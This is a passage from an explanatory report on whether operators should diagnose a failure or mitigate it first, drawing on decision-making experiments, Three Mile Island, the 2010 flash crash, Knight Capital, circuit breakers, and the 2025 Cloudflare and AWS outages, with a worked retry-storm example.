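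The athlete task also has no equivalent of a generic mitigation. Each treatment cures only one disorder, so participants who treat first have to guess the cause and risk a guilder on that guess.

*The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (1996), by Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, describes a simulated-ship experiment that came closer to testing a generic mitigation. Participants supervised four subsystems and had to diagnose a fault before they could correct it. When several faults occurred together, participants could give themselves more time to diagnose one by stabilising the others. Instead, they tended to keep investigating the fault they had started on and stop monitoring the rest of the ship, which the researchers call "cognitive lockup". This supports "mitigate first" more strongly than the athlete task does, because participants passed up an action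 that would have given them more time whatever the cause was. However, the researchers report large individual differences.

*Fault management in supervisory control* is a later study of a similar maritime task with students on maritime courses, who had at least some knowledge of ships. It reports that the 39 students in its first experiment also tended to take faults one at a time, and that false alarms slowed their problem solving.

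In the second experiment, 30 such students used a computer tool that advised them what to do. In one version they had to enter the symptoms themselves, while the other, automatic version supplied the correct action directly. Both versions gave the same advice, but students with the automatic version took more wrong actions. This suggests that an AI tool that gives operators an instant diagnosis may not settle the choice between diagnosing and responding first.

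None of these participants had years of practice at the job. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997 and found mixed evidence on expertise. In one study, economic aid professionals with six to eight years of experience took better account of conflicting goals than postgraduates about to enter the field. In another, two days of training in simulation techniques and social welfare made no difference to how well students ran a simulated welfare system. These tasks involved managing a whole system over time, so they reveal little about whether an expert would treat first or ask first.

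### Acting too much

People can also make the opposite mistake of acting when waiting would be better, a tendency called *action bias*. The athlete task is poorly suited to detecting it, because a needless treatment does almost no harm and the graph shows at once whether a treatment has worked. Many real systems respond late, and the evidence on those systems looks different.

Much of that evidence comes from *microworlds*, computer simulations in which participants run, say, a company or a town for simulated months or years. Hsiao and Richardson describe a capital investment task that the system dynamics specialist John Sterman used in 1989. His participants ignored the delay between making a correction and seeing its full effect. When the first correction seemed not to have worked, they made another. Then both took effect, the system overshot, and they had to correct it in the other direction.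 Hsiao and Richardson report that, with one exception, studies with quite different tasks confirmed that delays do harm.

In 1980, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner listed the habits of people who failed in microworlds, and these went beyond acting too much. According to Hsiao and Richardson's summary, some people kept changing their goals, while others clung to a single goal because it felt achievable. Others refused to make decisions, handed responsibility to someone else or blamed other people for the failure. Participants in the same simulation could act too hastily or fail to act at all.

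A delay would cause the same trouble in the shop. Suppose the operator restores the old returns policy, which is the right remedy, but refunds the agent has already approved keep going out for another fifteen minutes. After five minutes she sees no improvement, so she restores the old model, and after ten she restores the old payment software. When the wrong refunds stop, she will probably credit the payment software. She will also have removed two updates that were working properly, and she will be no closer to a diagnosis than if she had undone everything at once. To avoid this, she needs to work out before each remedy how long it will take to show an effect, then wait that long before changing anything else.

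## Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island: procedures that need no diagnosis

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread the effect of a remedy that was working and cut it back. They had far more at stake than the students in Kerstholt's experiments, and they faced about a hundred alarms within minutes, while the students had one graph to watch.

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far the plant had responded as designed. Stopping a train usually makes it safe, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Radioactive material in the core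 was giving off about 6 percent as much heat as before the shutdown, and water had to carry it away.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water and steam escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room indicated that the power that opened the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

### A wrong diagnosis within five minutes

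Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. This was in effect a generic mitigation, since adding water helps wherever the leak is. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure of the cooling water, and took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control and equipment might be damaged. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator named Edward Frederick switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

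About a minute later, the pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, where the level rose further. The level was rising because the reactor was losing water, but the operators took it as a sign of too much water and drained more.

The crew also explained away better evidence. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F. It often ran at about 200°F because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from when the relief valve had opened. At 4:11 an alarm signaled that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found and opened two closed valves that were keeping emergency water from the steam generators, but this fault had no significant effect on the outcome.

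At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve on the same line as the relief valve, which stopped the leak. In one of Frederick's two accounts, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and in the other, the crew could think of nothing else to do. The crew didn't turn the emergency pumps up again for nearly another hour, and by then as much as two-thirds of the core had been out of the water.

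The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that equipment failures started it and that inadequately trained operators turned what should have been a minor incident into a major one. The operators could have prevented this without knowing that the valve was stuck, either by leaving the emergency pumps on or by closing the backup valve as a precaution. Overfilling the system would have done much less harm than uncovering the core, so under the threshold model even a slight suspicion of a leak justified leaving the pumps running.

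### Starting from the readings

The plant had written instructions for a relief valve that stuck open. One emergency procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But emergency procedures at the time were *event-based*, meaning that each covered a particular accident, so a crew had to identify the accident before it could choose the right procedure. Operators who thought they had too much water had no reason to look up the procedures for a leak.

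After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to adopt *symptom-based* procedures, which a crew can follow from instrument readings without knowing what caused them. The procedures are organised around a short, ranked list of *critical safety functions*, the conditions that keep the core intact and the radioactive material contained. In plants designed by Westinghouse, the first three are, in order, keeping the nuclear reaction stopped, keeping the core cooled, and maintaining a heat sink (somewhere for the heat to go). One crew member checks a few readings for each function and gives it a colour, from green for satisfactory through yellow and orange to red. The crew deals with the worst colour first and uses the ranking to break ties.

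Suppose no water is reaching the steam generators, as in the first minutes at Three Mile Island. The heat sink turns red, and the crew switches to a procedure for restoring it. They try other ways to get water to the steam generators, such as lowering the pressure inside them so that different pumps can fill them. If the level in three of the four steam generators falls below 24 percent, the crew gives up on them and cools the core directly by pumping cold water into the reactor and letting hot water out. The crew can do all this without knowing why the water stopped.

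Some of the crew can look for the cause while others follow the procedure. In one simulated emergency, a supervisor and an operator worked through the emergency procedure while two colleagues looked for a leak. The supervisor then reached a step that needed a cooling circuit the others had shut off during their search. Because they had kept each other informed, they quickly found a way to reopen it.

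### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

That crew took part in the main test of how far such procedures can replace diagnosis. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied 11 crews at each of two plants. Some crews were working regular shifts and others consisted of licensed administrative staff. Each faced two emergencies on its plant's training simulator, without warning of what they would be. The researchers analysed 38 runs, using four scenarios that they had designed so that following the steps would not be enough:

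| Scenario | Runs | What went wrong | Gap in the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into one system | 11 | Reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe in another building | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how |
| Leak into two systems | 9 | The same leak broke through into a further cooling system | The right procedure existed, but most crews could not reach it by following the steps |
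| Heat sink lost | 8 | A relief valve leaked while crews were trying to get water to the steam generators | The procedure in use did not deal with the valve |
| Heat sink lost and restored | 10 | The same valve leaked, but crews got the water back | The next procedure contained steps that would have cut the water off again |

In the first scenario, alarms in two buildings suggested two separate accidents. Eight of the 11 crews worked out that a single leak explained both sets of alarms. Ten crews thought of closing a valve that might stop the leak, although the procedure they were following did not mention it. Six of them decided to close it at once, and four delayed, three because no procedure had told them to close it. One crew that went ahead pointed out that it could always reopen the valve, which is the argument for acting when R is small.

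The second scenario brought back the old problem of finding the right procedure. Modern procedures still have sections for particular accidents, and the route to the correct one depended on whether there was radiation in a neighbouring building when the crew reached a certain step. The researchers timed the radiation to appear later, and eight of the nine crews had no approved route to the instructions they needed. Two crews looped between two procedures. To escape the loop, one crew's technical adviser had to understand both the leak and the logic of the procedures. He worked out that leaving a pump off would change a pressure reading and so take the crew to the procedure they needed.

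### The same valve again

The two heat sink scenarios partly re-created Three Mile Island, with a relief valve that leaked while its indicator showed it closed. In the third scenario, the pressurizer level again rose while the pressure fell. Five of the eight crews recognised that steam was escaping from the top of the pressurizer. One crew closed the backup valve about five minutes after noticing the sudden rise and stopped the leak before any radioactive water spilled.

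Another crew saw the same signs and never connected them. Its supervisor went through the safety functions, found the heat sink red and core cooling only yellow, and concluded, "We have a problem but it is not yet critical." He followed the priorities correctly, which kept the crew working on the more urgent danger. But the leak continued, and radioactive water escaped into the reactor building.

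Crews in this scenario could also have started emergency injection, which the Three Mile Island operators had cut back because they trusted their own diagnosis too much. An earlier step had made the crews block its automatic start, and a note warned that they might need to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Most crews considered it, but only one decided to do it. Afterwards, six of the eight said they had believed they could not act until a reading met an explicit limit, although the procedure had left the decision to them. The limit for core cooling was a water level of 40 percent in the reactor vessel, by which time the risk of damage would have been considerably higher. The researchers ended the runs well before that, and the lowest level any crew reached was 76 percent. Injection could have delayed the return of water to the steam generators, which was a reason to hold back, but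 Roth and colleagues found little sign that crews had weighed the two risks.

In the fourth scenario, the procedures did better than the crews' judgment in one case and worse in others. One step called for injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews that reached this step skipped it because they thought the system was merely cooling down. Five were right, but the other two still had a leaking valve. One of those two crews later noticed that the cooling water was too close to its boiling point, one of the listed conditions that always call for injection. The crew started the pumps and kept the core supplied with water without ever suspecting the valve. At Three Mile Island, the same rule would have called for injection within about six minutes.

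A rule also led one crew to start injection although there was no leak, because the pressurizer level had dropped below 4 percent during normal cooling. A needless injection can delay recovery or even cut off the steam generators again. Eight crews had to decide whether to follow their procedure's instruction to close the valves supplying the steam generators. All eight refused, because they had just opened those valves to save the heat sink. In its 1983 guidelines, the industry had warned that operators would need some judgment at this point.

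At least one crew in each scenario, or about 10 percent overall, failed to find the source of the trouble. Roth and colleagues say that even crews that followed the procedures by rote would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe core damage, though only after conditions had become much worse. If so, the procedures worked as their designers intended, protecting the core without a diagnosis, and diagnosis mainly helped limit the damage along the way. The researchers put more weight on diagnosis. They argue that nobody can write a procedure for every combination of faults, so plants should train crews to work out what is happening, but they accept that their results do not settle the matter.

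Both readings go somewhat beyond the data. No group of crews followed the steps by rote for comparison, and the researchers chose scenarios they expected to expose gaps. The study is good evidence that such gaps exist and that most crews can cope with them, but it can't show how often a real emergency would contain one.

### Why the method suits a reactor

A reactor can fail in many ways, but nearly all the dangerous failures threaten the same few functions. The crew has time to look for the cause if the nuclear reaction has stopped, water covers the core, and heat is being removed from it. The physics is also well understood, so operators can use temperature and pressure together to work out how close the water is to boiling, whatever made the pressure fall. The operators at Three Mile Island had both readings and should have recognized from them that they were losing water.

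Readings can replace a diagnosis only if they measure the right thing. In 1979, operators judged a valve's position from a light that indicated electric power, and the water in the whole system from the level in one tank. The crews in the 1994 study had a gauge for the water in the reactor vessel itself. Their valve indicator was also wrong, but that did less harm because the conditions for starting injection did not depend on it.

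Finally, crews can rehearse emergencies on simulators that behave much like the real reactor. This reveals flaws in the procedures, as well as mistakes by the crews, before a real emergency. During one of the simulated leaks, a supervisor noticed that a badly worded step would send him to the instructions for a ruptured steam generator tube precisely because there was no sign of a rupture. He asked his shift supervisor for permission to ignore the step, and the plant later corrected the wording.

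## Automated trading in 2010 and 2012: a pause that helped and a rollback that did harm

Share prices are less predictable than the physics of a reactor because they depend on what thousands of traders and their programs predict the others will do. An exchange is therefore unlikely to work out why prices are collapsing while it is happening, but it has a simple remedy: it can pause trading. On 6 May 2010, a computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds, and a sudden fall in prices ended.

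### Five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down because of the European debt crisis. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

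High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then resold them, mostly to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investor's program sold faster when trading volume rose, so this trading sped up its selling even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent. By then, offers to buy it had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

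At 2:45:28, CME's computer stopped matching buyers with sellers. Two weeks later, CME's executive chairman explained the rule behind this pause to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Many traders leave *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. In the last second before the pause, a stop order for 150 contracts helped push the price from 1,062 points to 1,059. That set off another order for 150, which took the price to 1,056, where more orders were waiting.

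CME's rule applies when stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than six points, or about half a percent. Trading then pauses for five seconds, during which traders can enter, change and cancel orders. On 6 May, trading resumed at 1,056.75 points, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

The rule refers only to the price, so applying it requires no theory of the cause. A mistyped order, a hacked account, a faulty program or a real panic could each have triggered the pause. Twelve days later, the two staffs wrote in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that they still couldn't completely rule out a typing error, hacking or terrorism.

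Their final report put the investor's selling program at the start of the chain of events. But the program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. If the program did start the crash, the pause worked without removing the trigger. Prices had been falling because sales were setting off more sales while buyers stayed away, and a short interruption gave buyers time to return.

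People were still disputing the cause more than five years later, so an exchange that waited for an agreed diagnosis would have had to wait at least that long. News reports identified the investor as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney (2010). In a June survey, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, reports that survey but concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market, and researchers argued over how much he had contributed.

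The main evidence that the pause caused the recovery is that the recovery followed it, and buyers might have returned at those prices anyway. The recovery was also incomplete at first. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

### Pauses that drove buyers away

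Pauses did harm elsewhere on the same afternoon. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff then tried to work out whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with less generous offers, and many withdrew completely.

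Each firm had a good reason to stop and investigate, but together their pauses left the market without the buyers it needed. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below where they had started, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in falling shares, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges that had not. Less than two minutes after New York slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, its shares sold for one cent. Duffy argued that inconsistent rules had made such falls worse, though he spoke for an exchange whose own rule compared well with New York's. According to the preliminary report, others believed that slowing trading had instead attracted buyers and softened the fall.

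Regulators and exchanges soon closed this route with a trial rule. If the price of a covered share moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every US exchange.

### The rollback at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs began sending unwanted orders, and the staff made things worse by removing the latest change. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

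The program took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the required number of shares. Knight had written new code for it because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors' orders that day. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused a *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

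Power Peg had a dormant fault of its own. It originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged release could reveal little, because the scheme that used the flag did not start until 1 August. That morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Staff did not generally read these messages, and nobody acted on them.

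After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. They looked for the problem while the program went on trading.

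In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since it was the latest change. But the old code was still installed and flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Handled normally | Power Peg sends orders without stopping |
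| New | Handled normally | Handled normally |

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of the fault, and also paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC does not say when the staff removed the new code or how much of the loss came afterwards, so its account does not show how much harm the rollback did.

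### Stopping without a diagnosis

The pause in Chicago relied on five seconds without trading doing little harm. Knight's rollback relied on the assumption that the old version would work, as it had until the flagged orders arrived. A known-good state can be trusted only on inputs it has already handled, so before rolling back, an operator needs to check whether anything outside the software has changed since the old version last ran.

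The operator in the shop could make the same mistake. Suppose the new payment software marks an order "R" when a customer asks for a receipt, but the old software treats "R" as an instruction to refund the order. If she restores the old software while the website still adds the mark, every customer who asks for a receipt will get a refund.

Knight would have done better to disconnect the program from the market, because it could not have sent orders without a connection, whatever the fault was. In the threshold model, p was close to 1 for stopping new losses, and R was mainly the cost of leaving customers' orders unfilled. That cost was not trivial, because the program handled at least 1 percent of trading in US-listed shares. But if the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have saved about $410 million.

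Knight was able to stop the program and eventually did, but according to the SEC, it lacked a procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally and clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. Some strategies in one of the firm's trading groups shut down automatically when they lost too much money, but the program that sent the orders had no similar safeguard.

An automatic limit could have acted much faster than the staff. The account where the unwanted trades appeared had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions passed $2 million in about one second. The screen staff used to monitor the firm's positions didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

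In Chicago, prices were falling partly because they had already fallen, so an interruption could end the fall. At Knight, disconnecting the program would have stopped the losses only until it was trading again and received a flagged order. Staff would still have needed to diagnose the fault before reconnecting, but they could have looked for the cause without losing $10 million a minute, and the 97 emails included the name of the old function.

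Knight had an earlier chance to build a general stop for erroneous orders. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight found the cause and changed that system to make the same mistake less likely. The SEC criticised it for not also asking whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, whatever the reason for them. Knight's diagnosis was correct, but the repair was too specific to help the following August.

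### When traders can see a halt coming

A *circuit breaker* halts a whole market when prices move by a set amount in a day. US exchanges introduced such rules after the crash of October 1987, but the fall of May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Critics argue that these rules can cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. A trader who may want to sell later has a reason to sell now if she fears the market will halt first. Her sale pushes prices closer to the trigger, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

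China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Under a rule introduced that month, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main share index rose or fell by more than 5 percent, and the market closed for the day if the change exceeded 7 percent (BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, 2016). On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the 5 percent halt came at about 1:13 p.m. Prices plunged when trading resumed, and the market closed early.

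On 7 January, China's stock market closed less than half an hour after opening. According to DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016), the exchanges had been open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the circuit-breaker rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but said it had done more harm than good.

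*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares mathematical models of a market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices in the model approach the trigger, they swing much more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely (the magnet effect). The researchers report that market data support these predictions. They also conclude that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect is a drawback of the rule but doesn't prove that the rule fails.

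The wider evidence is mixed. Many studies are about *price limits*, which prevent a single share from trading above or below a set price but do not close the market. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, and one on US Treasury bond futures that found that prices tended to turn back before reaching the limit. It concludes that there is no consensus.

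Researchers also disagree about China's circuit breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts increased volatility and made prices slower to reflect the news. But the rule was in force for only four trading days and closed the market on two of them, so there is very little evidence to separate its effect from the effect of bad economic news.

One defence of circuit breakers is that China's was badly designed. Analysts told Fortune that its triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. In the United States, the triggers are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, and only the last closes the market for the day.

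The US rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread:

| Date | Time of the 15-minute halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that these halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from financial firms, so it was partly judging its own members' rules. On three of the four days, the index finished below the level that had triggered the halt, but it never fell far enough to trigger another. This is evidence that a halt does not have to start a rush to the next trigger, although nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

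Hui Chen, one of the economists who built the model, asked MIT Sloan readers whether such frequent pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". In March 2020, traders knew why prices were falling, and 15 minutes without trading could not change the news about the virus. A halt helps more when prices are falling because buyers have briefly disappeared, as in May 2010. An automatic rule can't distinguish these situations, so it will sometimes stop traders who are responding sensibly to bad news.

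The pause in Chicago also gave traders less reason to rush, because being unable to sell for five seconds is a much smaller risk than being unable to sell until the next day. The Chicago pause was triggered by a sudden jump caused by stop orders, whereas anyone in China could watch the index approach the 5 percent trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a similar change to the trigger for market-wide halts. In its model, a halt pulls prices towards the trigger less if the trigger depends on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen.

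## The AWS and Cloudflare outages of 2025

A failure in an online service can make itself worse, as the one in the Chicago market did. In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, repaired the fault behind an outage in less than three hours but needed almost twelve more to end the disruption. A month later, a simpler fault hit Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Most of that traffic recovered once engineers restored an earlier version of one file, but they had taken more than two hours to identify that file as the problem.

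Each company published a *postmortem*, a written account of an incident, its causes and the response.

### Cloudflare: a network that kept recovering

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a *feature file*, which lists the characteristics, or features, it uses. Every few minutes a database query builds a new version of the file, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines. According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), the model used about 60 features and the software had a limit of 200.

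On 18 November, staff changed the access permissions on the database. The query then returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file over the limit. The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

Staff were applying the permissions change to the database gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change, so the network kept failing and recovering until every part had the change and every file was bad.

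| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 a.m. | Staff change the database permissions |
| 11:28 a.m. | First errors appear (11:20 elsewhere in the postmortem) |
| 11:32 a.m. | Engineers begin to investigate |
| 1:05 p.m. | Engineers bypass the failing software for two services |
| 1:37 p.m. | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 2:24 p.m. | Engineers stop new files from going out and finish testing an old one |
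| 2:30 p.m. | The old file is in place worldwide, and most traffic flows again |
| 5:06 p.m. | All services work normally |

Internal faults rarely repair themselves every few minutes, whereas an attacker can stop and start. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks. Then its public status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, and some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

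There was a second false lead. A storage service called Workers KV was responding slowly, and other services that relied on it were failing, so it looked like the source of the trouble. Engineers tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. In all, they took just over two hours from the first errors to settle on the feature file. Cloudflare does not say when they gave up the idea of an attack, so two hours is the most that it can have cost them. (A later Cloudflare post, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the whole failure at about two hours and ten minutes, but the times in the postmortem add up to about three hours.)

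When a network sometimes recovers by itself, it is also harder to tell whether a remedy worked. If half of the database had the new permissions, half of all new files would be good, so a useless remedy would appear to work half of the time. To get the chance of a false success below 5 percent, engineers would have had to see five good files in a row, which takes about 25 minutes.

### Acting on part of a diagnosis

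According to Cloudflare, its engineers first reduced the harm about half an hour before they were confident of the trigger, when they switched Workers KV and a login service called Access to an earlier version of the traffic software. The earlier version had the same problem with the file, but it did less damage there. The engineers needed to know only which software the two services depended on, not why it was failing. Like Knight Capital, they relied on old code to handle new inputs. This time the old code did better than the new, and because they used it only for certain internal services, a bad result would have affected less of the network.

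Engineers worked on several repairs at once, and restoring an older feature file was the fastest. They first stopped the system from producing and sending new files, since the next bad one would have replaced the old file within minutes. They then sent out the old file and restarted the traffic software. They did not need to reverse the database permissions change or know why the file had grown.

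Cloudflare's systems automatically collected debugging information about each error to help find the cause, and this used so much processing power that it slowed down traffic. Recovery also caused a smaller failure. From 2:40 to 3:30 p.m., a backlog of people trying to log in, many of them repeatedly, overwhelmed Cloudflare's control panel for customers. Engineers fixed this by letting the control panel's systems handle more requests at once.

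### AWS: a failure that outlasted its cause

The AWS outage began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's entries in this directory up to date. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an outdated list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted the outdated one. This left the main entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia empty, and the automation could not repair it.

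| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, but customers still cannot start new servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin selective restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers begin to start again |
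| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover |
| 1:50 p.m. | New servers start normally, with no remaining limits |

Diagnosis was fast this time, taking 50 minutes. But repairing DNS did not end the failure.

Before AWS can start a customer's virtual server on a physical machine, a management program must hold a *lease* on that machine. The program keeps the lease by checking in every few minutes, which depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out across the region. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

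When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the leases on a very large number of machines at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt went back into the queue, which made the queue longer and the next attempts slower, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

It fits the definition of a *metastable failure*, one that outlasts its trigger. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for such failures, based on years of operating large systems. Engineers had previously called them by many names, such as retry storms and death spirals. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem. Metastable failure has since become common enough in computing that researchers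 include it in tests of AI agents that repair software.

### A retry storm in numbers

Suppose the shop's order system can answer 100 requests a second and customers send 60. If a customer's app gets no answer within one second, it abandons the request and immediately retries, up to three times. The system handles requests in the order they arrive, including those already abandoned. It then freezes for two seconds.

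| Second | Order system | Attempts arriving | Attempts waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | Frozen | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | Working | 180 | 260 |
| 4 | Working | 240 | 400 |
| 5 | Working | 240 | 540 |

When the freeze ends, 180 attempts are waiting, which the order system needs 1.8 seconds to process. Every new request therefore gets its answer too late, and by then the app has sent another. Each customer now makes four attempts, so 60 customers a second produce 240 attempts a second. The order system is working at full speed, but nobody gets an answer in time. If the freeze had lasted one second, only 60 attempts would have been waiting, every answer would have arrived within the limit, and the system would have recovered on its own.

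An operator who asks what went wrong will find the freeze, and she will be right. But the freeze is already over, so there is nothing left to undo. Some of her other options fail as well:

| Remedy | Attempts per second | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more after the freeze | 240 | 100 | Stuck |
| Admit 40 customers a second | 160 | 100 | Stuck |
| Admit 20 customers a second | 80 | 100 | Recovers |
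| Allow one retry instead of three | 120 | 100 | Stuck |
| Allow no retries | 60 | 100 | Recovers |
| Double the capacity | 240 | 200 | Stuck |

The general rule comes from Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

capacity ÷ (largest increase in work × largest loss of capacity)

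In the shop, failure can multiply the work by four, so the safe load is 100/4, or 25 customers a second. If overload also halved the speed of the order system, the safe load would be 100/(4 × 2), or 12.5. A shop that never went above 25 would leave three-quarters of its capacity idle, so most operators accept the risk of running above the safe load.

Turning away 40 of every 60 customers is less drastic than it sounds, because the service is already failing all 60. If the operator does it for a minute, the queue empties and she can gradually let everyone back in. A smaller, seemingly more cautious cut would turn customers away without ending the failure, and she might then conclude that cutting load does not work.

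Restarting the order system would not be enough either, and she also has to reduce the load. A restart would clear the queue, but 240 attempts would still arrive every second, so more than a second's work would be waiting again after about 0.7 seconds.

### How often this happens

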